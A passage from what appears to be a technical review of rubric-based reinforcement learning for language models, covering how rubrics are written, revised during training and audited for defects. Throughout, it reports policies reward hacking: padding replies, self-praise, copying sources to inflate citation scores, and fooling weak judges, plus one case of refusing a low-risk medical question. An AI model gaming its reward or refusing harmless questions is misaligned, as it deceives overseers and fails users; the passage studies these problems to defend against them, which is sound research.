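| Rewards used in training | Poor | Good | Excellent |
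|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Correct: 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.2% | 54.8% | 45.0% |
| Poor answers scored too high: 0.3, 0.8, 1 | 3.6% | 53.0% | 43.5% |
| Good and excellent answers tied: 0, 1, 1 | 0.04% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Overrating the poor answers by 0.3 barely changes the result, but overrating the good ones by 0.2 cuts the share of excellent answers from 45% to 10%. Training still removes nearly all the poor answers, but the policy never learns to prefer an excellent answer to a good one because both get the same reward. A bad answer that the rubric scores near the top would do even more harm, because training would make it far more common.

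A policy rarely writes excellent answers before training, so developers can take them from stronger models or have a model rewrite weaker ones. But a reward model trained directly on these answers can mislead the policy, for instance if it learns to reward the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers can use the answers to write rubrics without carrying over such quirks, since rubric items describe what makes an answer good. Their workflow compares varied answers that are all great, and they report that the resulting rubrics substantially reduce over-optimization.

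A rubric writer could still turn a stylistic habit into an item, such as the preference for "overly lengthy" replies in the work of Findeis and colleagues. But because the rubric is written, a person can read that item and delete it. Instead of borrowing answers, a rubric writer can compare the policy's own answers as they improve during training.

### Using expert writing as the better answer

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) takes its better answers from good, human-written academic papers. The team removed one section, such as the introduction, from each paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. When the same two models compared the sections, they preferred the machine-written one 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With an ordinary rubric written by a model, the machine-written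 section scored higher every time.

The rubrics had listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A replacement section that summarised the whole paper could satisfy nearly every item, while the human author lost points for leaving things out on purpose. Training on such a rubric would teach a policy to summarise the whole paper in every section.

Li and colleagues corrected the prompt that generates the rubrics rather than each rubric separately. In every round, a model receives the current prompt, the average gap between human and machine scores, and examples where the rubric ranked them in the wrong order. It then proposes a revision to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit stops the model from adding more and more requirements.

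They tried this on 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which they held back for validation. On those five, the human score minus the machine score started at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Most of the change came from the machine text, whose score fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the score for the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new rubrics reward writing that serves the section's own purpose, is selective about content and uses few words.

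The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round, they generated a second set of rubrics aimed at the model's remaining faults and trained it again. They kept a third set for evaluation only. With GPT-5.6 as the judge and human writing fixed at 10, the model's lowest score across the three sets rose from 8.1 to 9.6. Claude 5.5 Opus came next with 9.4.

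The Qwen model's lead over Claude comes entirely from the first set of rubrics, which it had trained on. Both models scored 9.6 on the third set. The second set fails the method's own test, because GPT-5.6 used it to score the writing and rated eight of the ten models above the human authors, including Qwen3.5-27B before training. Whether a rubric favours human writing therefore depends on the judge as well as the wording.

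With only one round, the same method raised the model's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested. For Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge used in training was too weak. The task may be another reason, because the model received only the article's title and the section heading. It had to recall the facts from memory, and training with a rubric about good writing can't add any that it lacked.

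Meta first described the work in a September 2026 blog post. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta researcher Jason Weston announced it on X with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". "Slop" is a common term for poor machine-written text. The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons, all judged by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories.

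Margins that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even for the papers, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's win rate runs from 65% to 99%. But the researchers had designed the rubrics and knew which faults the rubrics were meant to remove, so other readers might prefer the trained model less often. All 38 judgments compared the model with its own earlier version, so the claim that it writes nearly as well as an expert, or better than the leading models, rests on the rubric scores alone.

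## Revising the rubric while training runs

A rubric written from a model's failures goes out of date as training changes the model. The model starts making errors that no rubric item covers, such as the overviews that led Viswanathan and colleagues to add their universal criterion.

Old items also stop distinguishing between replies as the policy improves. If each of eight replies has a 50% chance of passing an item, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% at a 90% pass rate and 92% at a 99% pass rate. An item that nearly every reply passes is called saturated. A rubric full of saturated items gives the policy very little to learn from, even if its answers are still mediocre.

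### Adding a rule after a first run

The simplest remedy is to stop the run, read the outputs, add a rule and train again. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this with Rubicon, a system for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on creative writing and emotional conversation. In the first runs, the policy quickly learned to raise its reward without writing better. The team collected the rollouts with abnormally high rewards and sorted them into recurring patterns.

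The rule they wrote covers opening with praise for the user's question and praising the reply itself, as in "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." Rezaei and colleagues point out that self-praise often misleads the judge into accepting a reply's claim that its advice is relevant.

In later training stages, a reply with either habit got a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. A fixed deduction would have been weaker, because training could still favor praise that raised the reward by more than the deduction. However, with a zero, a false alarm removes the entire reward for a good reply. The checker's instructions therefore include near misses that it should not flag, such as a sentence that calls artificial intelligence an interesting field, which praises the subject rather than the question.

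Huang and colleagues report that the rule prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for its separate effect. Rubicon as a whole raised the average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following from 65.3 to 70.5, but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retested the released model and found gains on open-ended tasks and losses on IFEval and IFBench, a similar test.

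New rubric items may undo what earlier ones taught. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, its IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. Removing an item because the policy has mastered it is therefore risky, since the reward may no longer prevent the old error from returning.

### New items at every step

A rubric revised only by reading outputs between runs goes out of date during each run. Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds items before every update of the policy. For each prompt, it compares the current policy's replies with those of a control model, which is either the model from before training or the policy from one step earlier. o3-mini reads eight such pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted items. Each new item must refer to something in one of the two replies, because o3-mini may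 not add requirements from its own knowledge. The method then merges duplicates and adds the remaining items, about eight, to the human-written ones. The new items apply only to that step, and the next time the prompt comes up, the method starts again from the human-written rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding items. Suppose that a reply's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. Then

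error in the training direction ≤ C × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

where C depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that every item in the rubric is a true criterion. If o3-mini turns an accidental difference between two replies into a requirement, the error may grow.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics with and without the extra items. The extra items improved results by up to 8% on general benchmarks and on the team's own test prompts. Using the policy from one step earlier as the control worked about as well as using the original model.

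*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps useful new rubric items from one step to the next. Its policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a set of items that apply throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's reports on a question and the material they drew on, then adds positive items for good points that the rubric lacks and negative items for bad habits. For example, a policy might copy retrieved text word for word because a copied sentence always matches its source, which raises the citation score. A negative item for copying can cancel that gain.

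To stop the list from growing without limit, the program drops new items on which all the reports score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top few. For a yes-or-no item that a share p of the reports passes, this is

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation of an item's pass/fail scores is 0.50 when half the reports pass and 0.33 when seven out of eight pass. The rule picks the items the policy can currently learn most from, but as described it doesn't factor in their importance. An item about invented sources, which one report in eight fails, could lose its place to a minor style item that half the reports fail. If invented sources later become common, GPT-4.1 has to notice the problem again.

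Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research at 64.9. This gain doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed, because it comes from the whole training stage, which also rewarded correct formatting, searching and citations.

### Keeping a record of earlier revisions

A rubric writer that sees only the current outputs has no record of earlier fixes, so it may repeat one that failed 50 steps ago. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing the history of the training run in a searchable database. The paper tests both a single rubric shared by all prompts and a separate rubric for each prompt. Each update has four stages.

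1. GPT-OSS-120B, which also serves as the judge, writes a diagnostic report on each rollout. It receives the correct answer if there is one. The report covers signs of reward hacking, whether the performance is normal for this point in training, which items may have encouraged the behaviour, and what the policy should learn next.

2. GPT-5.1 condenses the reports into a summary of the batch, with the recurring patterns, the weakest item and any signs of saturation.

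3. The program retrieves the last four summaries. GPT-5.1 also writes about ten search queries to find older evidence, such as earlier attempts to correct the same fault.

4. GPT-5.1 chooses whether to correct a fault, raise the standard or leave the rubric mostly alone. To carry this out it can create, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split items. It then stores its changes and reasons for later updates to consult.

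A few anchor items, such as one for a correct final answer, must stay as they are. The instructions also cap the sum of the positive weights at 5, but GPT-5.1's revisions don't always stay within that limit. In one of the paper's four worked examples, the revised rubric's positive weights add up to 5.70.

Another example shows why the history of earlier updates can matter. A user who has missed a dose of amoxicillin asks whether to double the next one. The policy refuses to answer and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist, although the standard advice is simply not to double the dose. The database records that an earlier update penalized refusals, after which the policy became too direct about dangerous dosing questions. GPT-5.1 therefore writes a narrower penalty (−0.75) for refusing a clearly low-risk question without offering next steps or a reason. It also adds a reward (+0.90)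 for standard advice that includes warning signs.

These records are useful but weak evidence. GPT-5.1 makes about three edits per update, and no controlled test shows which of them caused a later change in behaviour. The record of the failed penalty is one model's interpretation of what happened.

Memory made the rubrics steadier. Across three training runs, Wu and colleagues found that updates reversed a change within eight steps 118 times without memory and 75 times with it.

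The kind of update changed too. Corrections fell from 53% of updates in the first 80 steps to 9% in the last 80, while the share that left the rubric mostly unchanged rose from 22% to 75%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system first removes bad habits, then raises its standards, then stabilizes. The instructions may explain some of this pattern, though, because they give GPT-5.1 the current step and the total number of steps, which might lead it to change the rubric less near the end of training.

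With one shared rubric, the updates use about 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion over a 400-step run. Training doesn't have to wait for them, because the judge keeps using the current rubric until the next version is ready. A run takes about 80 hours this way, compared with 146 hours if every step waits for its update, and the results are nearly identical.

### Following a saturated item

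The paper's clearest example of raising the standard starts with a request for exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy produces "Secures messages online", "Protects important information" and "Helps keep systems safe". The format is correct, as recent summaries show it nearly always is, but the three points have almost the same meaning.

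GPT-5.1 cuts the weight of the format item from 1.00 to 0.25, tightens the coverage item and adds two others. After the update, the policy answers "Enables encrypted key exchange", "Authenticates websites at scale" and "Supports signatures without shared secrets". The weights below come from the paper. The totals assume that the judge passes the generic answer on every old item and fails it on the tightened item and both new ones.

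| Item | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all the user's stated constraints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has the exact format requested | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Covers the topic (new version: without repetition) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Is clear and readable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Names a distinct, concrete function in each bullet | | 0.75 |
| Carries as much information as the limit allows | | 0.75 |
| **Total for the generic answer** | **3.25** | **1.75** |
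| **Total for the specific answer** | **3.25** | **4.00** |

The old rubric gives both answers full marks, so the policy earns no extra reward for the better one. The new rubric separates them by 2.25 points.

If every reply has the right format, the format item doesn't affect the relative scores, whether its weight is high or low. Lowering the weight would therefore not change what the policy learns, although Wu and colleagues say that a high weight on a mastered format wastes training signal.

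Cutting the format item's weight matters only when a reply breaks the format, and then it can do harm. Suppose a reply names three concrete functions but one bullet runs to nine words. It fails both format items and the last item, which mentions the word limit, and scores 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 2.00. The generic answer, which follows the user's instructions exactly, scores 1.75. Under the old weight, the generic answer would have scored higher, at 2.50. The cut would therefore slightly encourage a policy that still writes an occasional overlong bullet to write more of them. Keeping the format item at its full weight would prevent this.

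The judge may also have been part of the problem. The old coverage item already asked for points about public-key cryptography "rather than generic online safety", so a strict judge could have failed the first answer without any change to the rubric.

### How much the revisions added

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science, medicine, instruction-following and creative writing. AMARIS scored highest on all seven benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the untrained model scored 35.0, the best earlier method scored 38.8, and AMARIS with separate rubrics scored 41.6. On HealthBench, the same three scored 22.7, 33.0 and 36.0.

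The lead on GPQA-Diamond is five or six more correct answers out of 198. The paper gives error bars of 0.39 points for that score and 1.06 for HealthBench, but these come from testing the same trained model five times. They don't include the variation between training runs, and a model from a second run with different random choices could score differently. The gains on all seven benchmarks, and similar ones with the smaller Qwen3-4B, make it less likely that AMARIS's lead is due to chance.

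Part of the lead has nothing to do with revising rubrics. When Wu and colleagues replaced the rubric with a single overall rating from the same judge, which also saw a reference answer where available, the model scored 39.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 33.5 on HealthBench. Both are slightly above the best earlier rubric method, so the judge or the training settings may explain some of the difference. A fairer test keeps these the same and changes only what happens to the rubric:

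| Separate rubrics for each prompt | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rubrics, never changed | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Revised without memory | 39.5 | 34.2 |
| Final rubrics from an AMARIS run, never changed | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| Revised with memory | 41.5 | 35.9 |

Revising the rubrics with memory added about two points on each benchmark, while hundreds of steps of revision without memory brought almost no improvement.

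The third row is more surprising. The team trained a new policy from the start using the final rubrics from a full AMARIS run, without changing them. That policy did almost as well as one whose rubrics changed during training. The gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 points are smaller than the error bars. With a shared rubric, the two policies tied on HealthBench.

A simpler reading of the table is that most of the benefit comes from better items. Wu and colleagues instead read the small gap as a sign that the policy benefits from different items at different times. A developer with the budget for two runs could use the first to improve the rubric and the second to train with the final rubric fixed. That rubric may not suit a different model, though, because the model may make different mistakes.

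### Changing the wording but not the requirement

Revising a rubric during training can lower its standards. If the rubric writer keeps looking at what the policy does, its items may shift towards what the policy already does well, much as some EvalGen reviewers relaxed a requirement from "all" to "most". *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) guards against this by allowing only limited changes.

Fan and Yoon start with the problem that a judge can give credit for things a reply doesn't contain. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The policy's reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that a judge had passed on a rubric item and deleted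 everything that satisfied that item. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82% of the edited replies, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 70%.

MetaRubric keeps the rubric fixed for a whole stage of training and revises it between stages. A separate grading pass first measures how often the policy fails each group of similar items. The method then adjusts the group's weight:

weight = base weight × exp(τ), where τ increases by η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

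If η is 0.5 and the policy fails one group 60% of the time, against an average of 40%, τ rises by 0.1 and that group's weight rises by about 10%. Groups the policy has mastered lose weight in the same way. Limits on τ keep an optional item from outweighing an essential one of the same kind, however often the policy fails the optional one.

A language model may then clarify an item's wording, such as by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which is much harder to satisfy with a vague remark. The program accepts the new wording only if it keeps the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with reference judgments on held-out cases.

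This caution means that MetaRubric cannot add a requirement. If the original rubric has no item against self-praise, reweighting or rewording the existing items will not create one. OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and AMARIS can all add such an item, but none of them has an equivalent test on held-out judgments before a new item takes effect.

MetaRubric improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points. Besides revising the rubric, the method has the judge check separately whether a reply contains the required content and whether it supports that content. It also rewards replies that let a small model answer factual questions. The gains reflect all of these changes together, so they are only indirect evidence that revising rubrics helps.

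### Measuring progress when the reward moves

Every change to a rubric makes the policy's earlier and later scores incomparable. In the cryptography example, the generic answer's score falls from 3.25 to 1.75 even though the answer is the same. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights doesn't help, because the score still drops from 100% to 44%. A graph of average reward would show a sudden drop at the step where the rubric changed, and deleting a difficult item would produce a sudden rise, though neither would reflect a change in the policy.

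GRPO can tolerate rubric changes during training because it compares replies to the same prompt under the same version of the rubric. PPO, which Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics, is more sensitive to them because it usually trains an additional model to predict the reward, and those predictions become outdated whenever the rubric changes.

Developers need a fixed measure to see whether the policy is improving. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policy ten times per pass through the training data, using the same held-out prompts and the original human-written items each time. This makes the results comparable, but it cannot show progress on faults that only the new items describe. Developers could measure that progress by saving some rollouts from each stage and regrading them all with the latest rubric. However, the latest rubric is also biased, because its items target the most recent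 policy's mistakes and may omit errors that earlier versions made.

Keeping the rubric fixed makes the reward easier to plot but no more trustworthy. Fan and Yoon trained a policy on fixed HealthBench rubrics, and its reward rose while three stronger judges, grading held-out replies, gave it lower scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a trained policy that beat its starting model on the rubric but lost to it when strong judges compared the replies without one. Some developers therefore leave the wording unchanged during training and try to make any rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores only a random selection of the items at each step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training.

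## Defective rubric items and how models exploit them

A policy can earn undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The judge may pass an item that the reply doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge grades every item correctly. A better judge helps with the first problem but not the second, which requires a better rubric. Poorly written items contribute to both, and developers can look for them before training starts.

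### Eight kinds of defect

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied error analysis to rubrics instead of model outputs. Three experts each reviewed 85 rubrics, giving 255 annotations. The rubrics came from two human-written collections and three model-written ones, including those of Viswanathan and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. In the first round, the experts wrote free-form critiques, from which GPT-5.2 proposed a taxonomy of failures. Over three more rounds, the experts labelled further rubrics and revised the taxonomy until no new failure modes appeared.

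The eight failure modes fall into three groups. Reliability failures make graders disagree, content validity failures make the rubric measure the wrong thing, and consequential validity failures make its scores less useful. The examples below are invented, and the percentages show how often each failure mode occurred in rubrics written by people and by models.

| Group | Failure mode | Example for a refund assistant | People | Models |
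|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | "Is appropriately helpful" | 53% | 87% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One item for the deadline, the amount and the reason | 26% | 60% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | "States the correct amount", without giving the amount | 42% | 47% |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | "Uses the phrase 'sorry for the inconvenience'" | 63% | 20% |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | The customer asks for the deadline, but no item covers it | 47% | 37% |
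| Consequential validity | Hackable | "Mentions at least five refund rules", relevant or not | 0% | 13% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Only "is polite" and "is in English" | 21% | 40% |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | "States the deadline" and "gives the last day for a refund" | 26% | 23% |

People tended to write items that were too strict, while models tended to write vague ones. The percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so the 0% rate of hackable rubrics among the human-written ones doesn't show that people avoid the problem.

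Pairs of experts gave the same label 87% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. They disagreed most often about whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid. All eight agreement rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a small sample, perhaps ten rubrics.

The number of defects in a rubric correlates only weakly with grading mistakes (0.16), so it poorly predicts whether the rubric will mislead a judge. Rubrics averaged 3.66 failure modes where the judge's preference contradicted the human one, compared with 3.15 where the two agreed.

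Qi and colleagues also tested automatic detection on 50 new rubrics. The best result was an F1 of 0.925 for subjective wording, from a majority vote over five runs of Gemini 3 Pro, but flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.84 if subjective wording was as common in the test set as in the table. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 0 on hackable rubrics, meaning they correctly identified none of them. Only about four of the 50 rubrics would have been hackable at the rates in the table, but hackability is the failure mode that matters most for training.

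A later version of the taxonomy adds badly chosen weights as a defect. In 10 of 48 human-written rubrics, items that a panel of five rated as more necessary tended to have lower weights. That version also tests detection by inserting defects into sound rubrics. A classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the inserted defect 75% of the time, compared with 57% for a strong language model.

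### Rewriting a defective item

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks, separates defects in a single item from those that only show in the whole rubric. Subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded wording belong to the first kind, and one item can have all three:

"Gives clear, accurate and appropriate information about refunds" (+8)

The item bundles three requirements. "Clear" and "appropriate" mean different things to different graders, and a judge can't check "accurate" without knowing the shop's terms.

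Stored traces can show what the item's author was worried about. Suppose that reviewers found two recurring errors. The assistant quoted today's 30-day limit to a customer who ordered on 12 March, when the limit was 60 days. It also listed every refund rule and left the customer to work out which one applied. Two items would cover these errors:

- "Does the reply say that the customer can get a refund until 11 May, or within 60 days of ordering?" (+5)
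- "Does the reply describe refund rules that don't apply to this order?" (−3)

The first item accepts either the calendar date or "60 days", because requiring the date would be too rigid. A separate item for "60 days" would reward the same fact twice. The judge can answer both questions if the rubric includes the relevant rules and someone supplies the facts for each order.

### Separating judge error from rubric limitations

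Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish the two sources of undeserved reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

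Three other models served as reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They graded the policy's replies but never supplied the reward. Two comparisons then separate the problems:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | What a gap points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge and reference judges | Replies and rubric | Judge | Judge error |
| Reference judges with and without the rubric | Replies and judges | Use of the rubric | Rubric limitations |

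Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were in the policy's favour. In science, for example, it wrongly passed an item in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly failed one in 4.4%.

### When the judge passes items that replies don't meet

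Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at items that the training judge had started to pass since the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed items that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly passed items)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the newly credited weight came from items that all three reference judges marked as unmet. The rise in medicine was almost the same for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

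Part of the rise could come from noise in the judge's verdicts, which can change by chance from one checkpoint to the next when a reply is borderline. When the policy stops making real progress, these chance changes make up a larger share of the newly passed items, even if the policy hasn't become better at fooling the judge.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate check. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 by step 450. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it did not show the decline.

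The evidence against the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is less certain. Against about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, it scored 80.2 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures. The three reference judges used to check it scored about the same, between 79.7 and 80.9. When they reject something that GPT-OSS-120B passed, they may be wrong, although they would all have to make the same mistake.

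The team used GPT-5.4 to explain 53,447 wrongly credited items, then sorted the explanations into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the reply met only some of them. For example, an item may require advice to see a doctor and a reason for it, and the judge passes a reply that gives only the advice.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the reply implied or left out.
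- In 29%, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Item writers can address the largest group by splitting items with several parts, so that a judge can't pass a whole item after checking only part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether this reduces exploitation.

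### When the rubric rewards a worse reply

In the second test, the reference judges compared the original model's replies to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% without it. Excluding ties, as the appendix does, changes these figures to 86.3% and 82.2%, so the conclusion is the same either way.

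The judges without a rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges' instructions account for some of this preference. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness, rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply, and rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall score. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the original model's shorter replies. Doctors or patients might have been more forgiving, but this part of the study includes no human ratings.

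The result was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Training seems to have made the replies worse by these judges' standards, but how much worse depends heavily on the prompts.

The training rubrics help explain why the policy wrote such long replies. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 rubrics. Items that reward the presence of content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, such as advice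 to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Within the same prompt, replies that met more presence items tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The policy apparently made more claims at about the same error rate, so the number of errors grew with the length of the reply. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim that the rubric's balance caused the decline.

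### Why presence items invite padding, and what penalties could change

Under a rubric made only of presence items, an extra sentence can raise the score but can't lower it. Suppose each extra claim in a medical reply has a 20% chance of meeting a new item worth 5 points. Each claim then adds 1 point on average, even if it is irrelevant to the patient, so training favors adding claims until the reply reaches the length limit.

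A rubric item with a negative weight can still encourage padding. One HealthBench item deducts 5 points for failing to recommend professional help, so a reply scores higher if it adds that recommendation. To discourage padding, an item has to penalise text that is present, such as a false statement or advice about a condition the user doesn't have.

Even then, a single yes-or-no penalty has a weakness, because the policy pays it only once. Suppose that each extra claim also has a 10% chance of being false, and one item takes away 15 points if the reply contains any false statement. With n extra claims, the average penalty is 15 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ):

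| Extra claims | Average gain | Average penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.1 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 13.2 | +6.8 |

The penalty deters small amounts of padding but not large amounts. Once a reply probably contains an error, further errors add almost nothing to the expected penalty, so a policy that already writes long replies would still have an incentive to make them longer.

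Items written from observed failures can do better, because reviewers who read the policy's replies can name several bad habits separately. One item might penalise repeated disclaimers, another treatments for conditions the user didn't mention, and a third invented statistics. A reply with all three faults loses points on each item. Such items are also easier to judge than "contains a false statement", which requires the judge to check every claim.

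Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, but they name targeted negative criteria as a next step. Related experiments give only partial evidence. Gunjal and colleagues found that pitfall items made no difference, but those items came from imagined errors. Huang and colleagues gave no separate figures for their rule against praise.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) also added criteria in their work at Meta on AdvancedIF, a benchmark and training method for following complex instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the AdvancedIF policies had learned to fool the judge with odd artifacts and wordy assessments of their own replies. *Rubric Dropout* describes the remedy as a fixed set of negative items added to rubrics to penalise known failures. Like the universal criterion in RLCF, a fixed set is easy to apply, but it can't cover a mistake specific to one medical question.

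Penalties also depend on the judge. The HealthBench rubrics that Fan and Yoon's policy learned to exploit already included negative items.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* leaves every item as written but removes a random selection of items from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. This is meant to make it less reliable for a model to earn reward through a trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every reply with a tidy summary to look "well-organized". All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same items so that GRPO can compare them fairly.

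The paper includes a short calculation to explain why this might work. If training removes each item independently with probability f, a reply's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. What remains is noise:

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ (weight × lead on the item)²

Suppose one reply leads by 4 points because of a single item, and another leads by 4 points because it gains 1 point on each of four items. With f = 0.5, the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first reply and 1 point for the second. Both have the same average lead, but the reward is a less reliable guide for the first reply. The paper offers this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

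In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, served as the reference judge. The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts and tested them every 20 steps on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400–600.

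| Items removed | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the best late score with dropout was 10 points below the ordinary policy's peak. A developer who can run a reference judge would gain more by saving the peak checkpoint than by continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is more useful when the peak is unknown. The results come from one run per condition and varied by model size. For example, removing 50% of the items made no difference to the smallest model's late medical score.

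Dropout works less well when a rubric has redundant items. If three items check the same thing, dropping half the items at random removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout therefore groups items with similar wording and removes them together. It raised the reference score and reduced undeserved credit at every model size in both subjects.

POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to items on which the replies in a group differ. It did worse, with a late medical score of 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. This may be because the items on which replies differ most include those the policy is learning to game. DR Tulu uses the same kind of difference to choose which new items to keep, but this result may not apply to it because it also adds penalties for bad habits.

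Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards the presence of content, a random half of the rubric will usually reward presence to about the same degree. The experiments don't measure this problem, because the reference judge also graded with a rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

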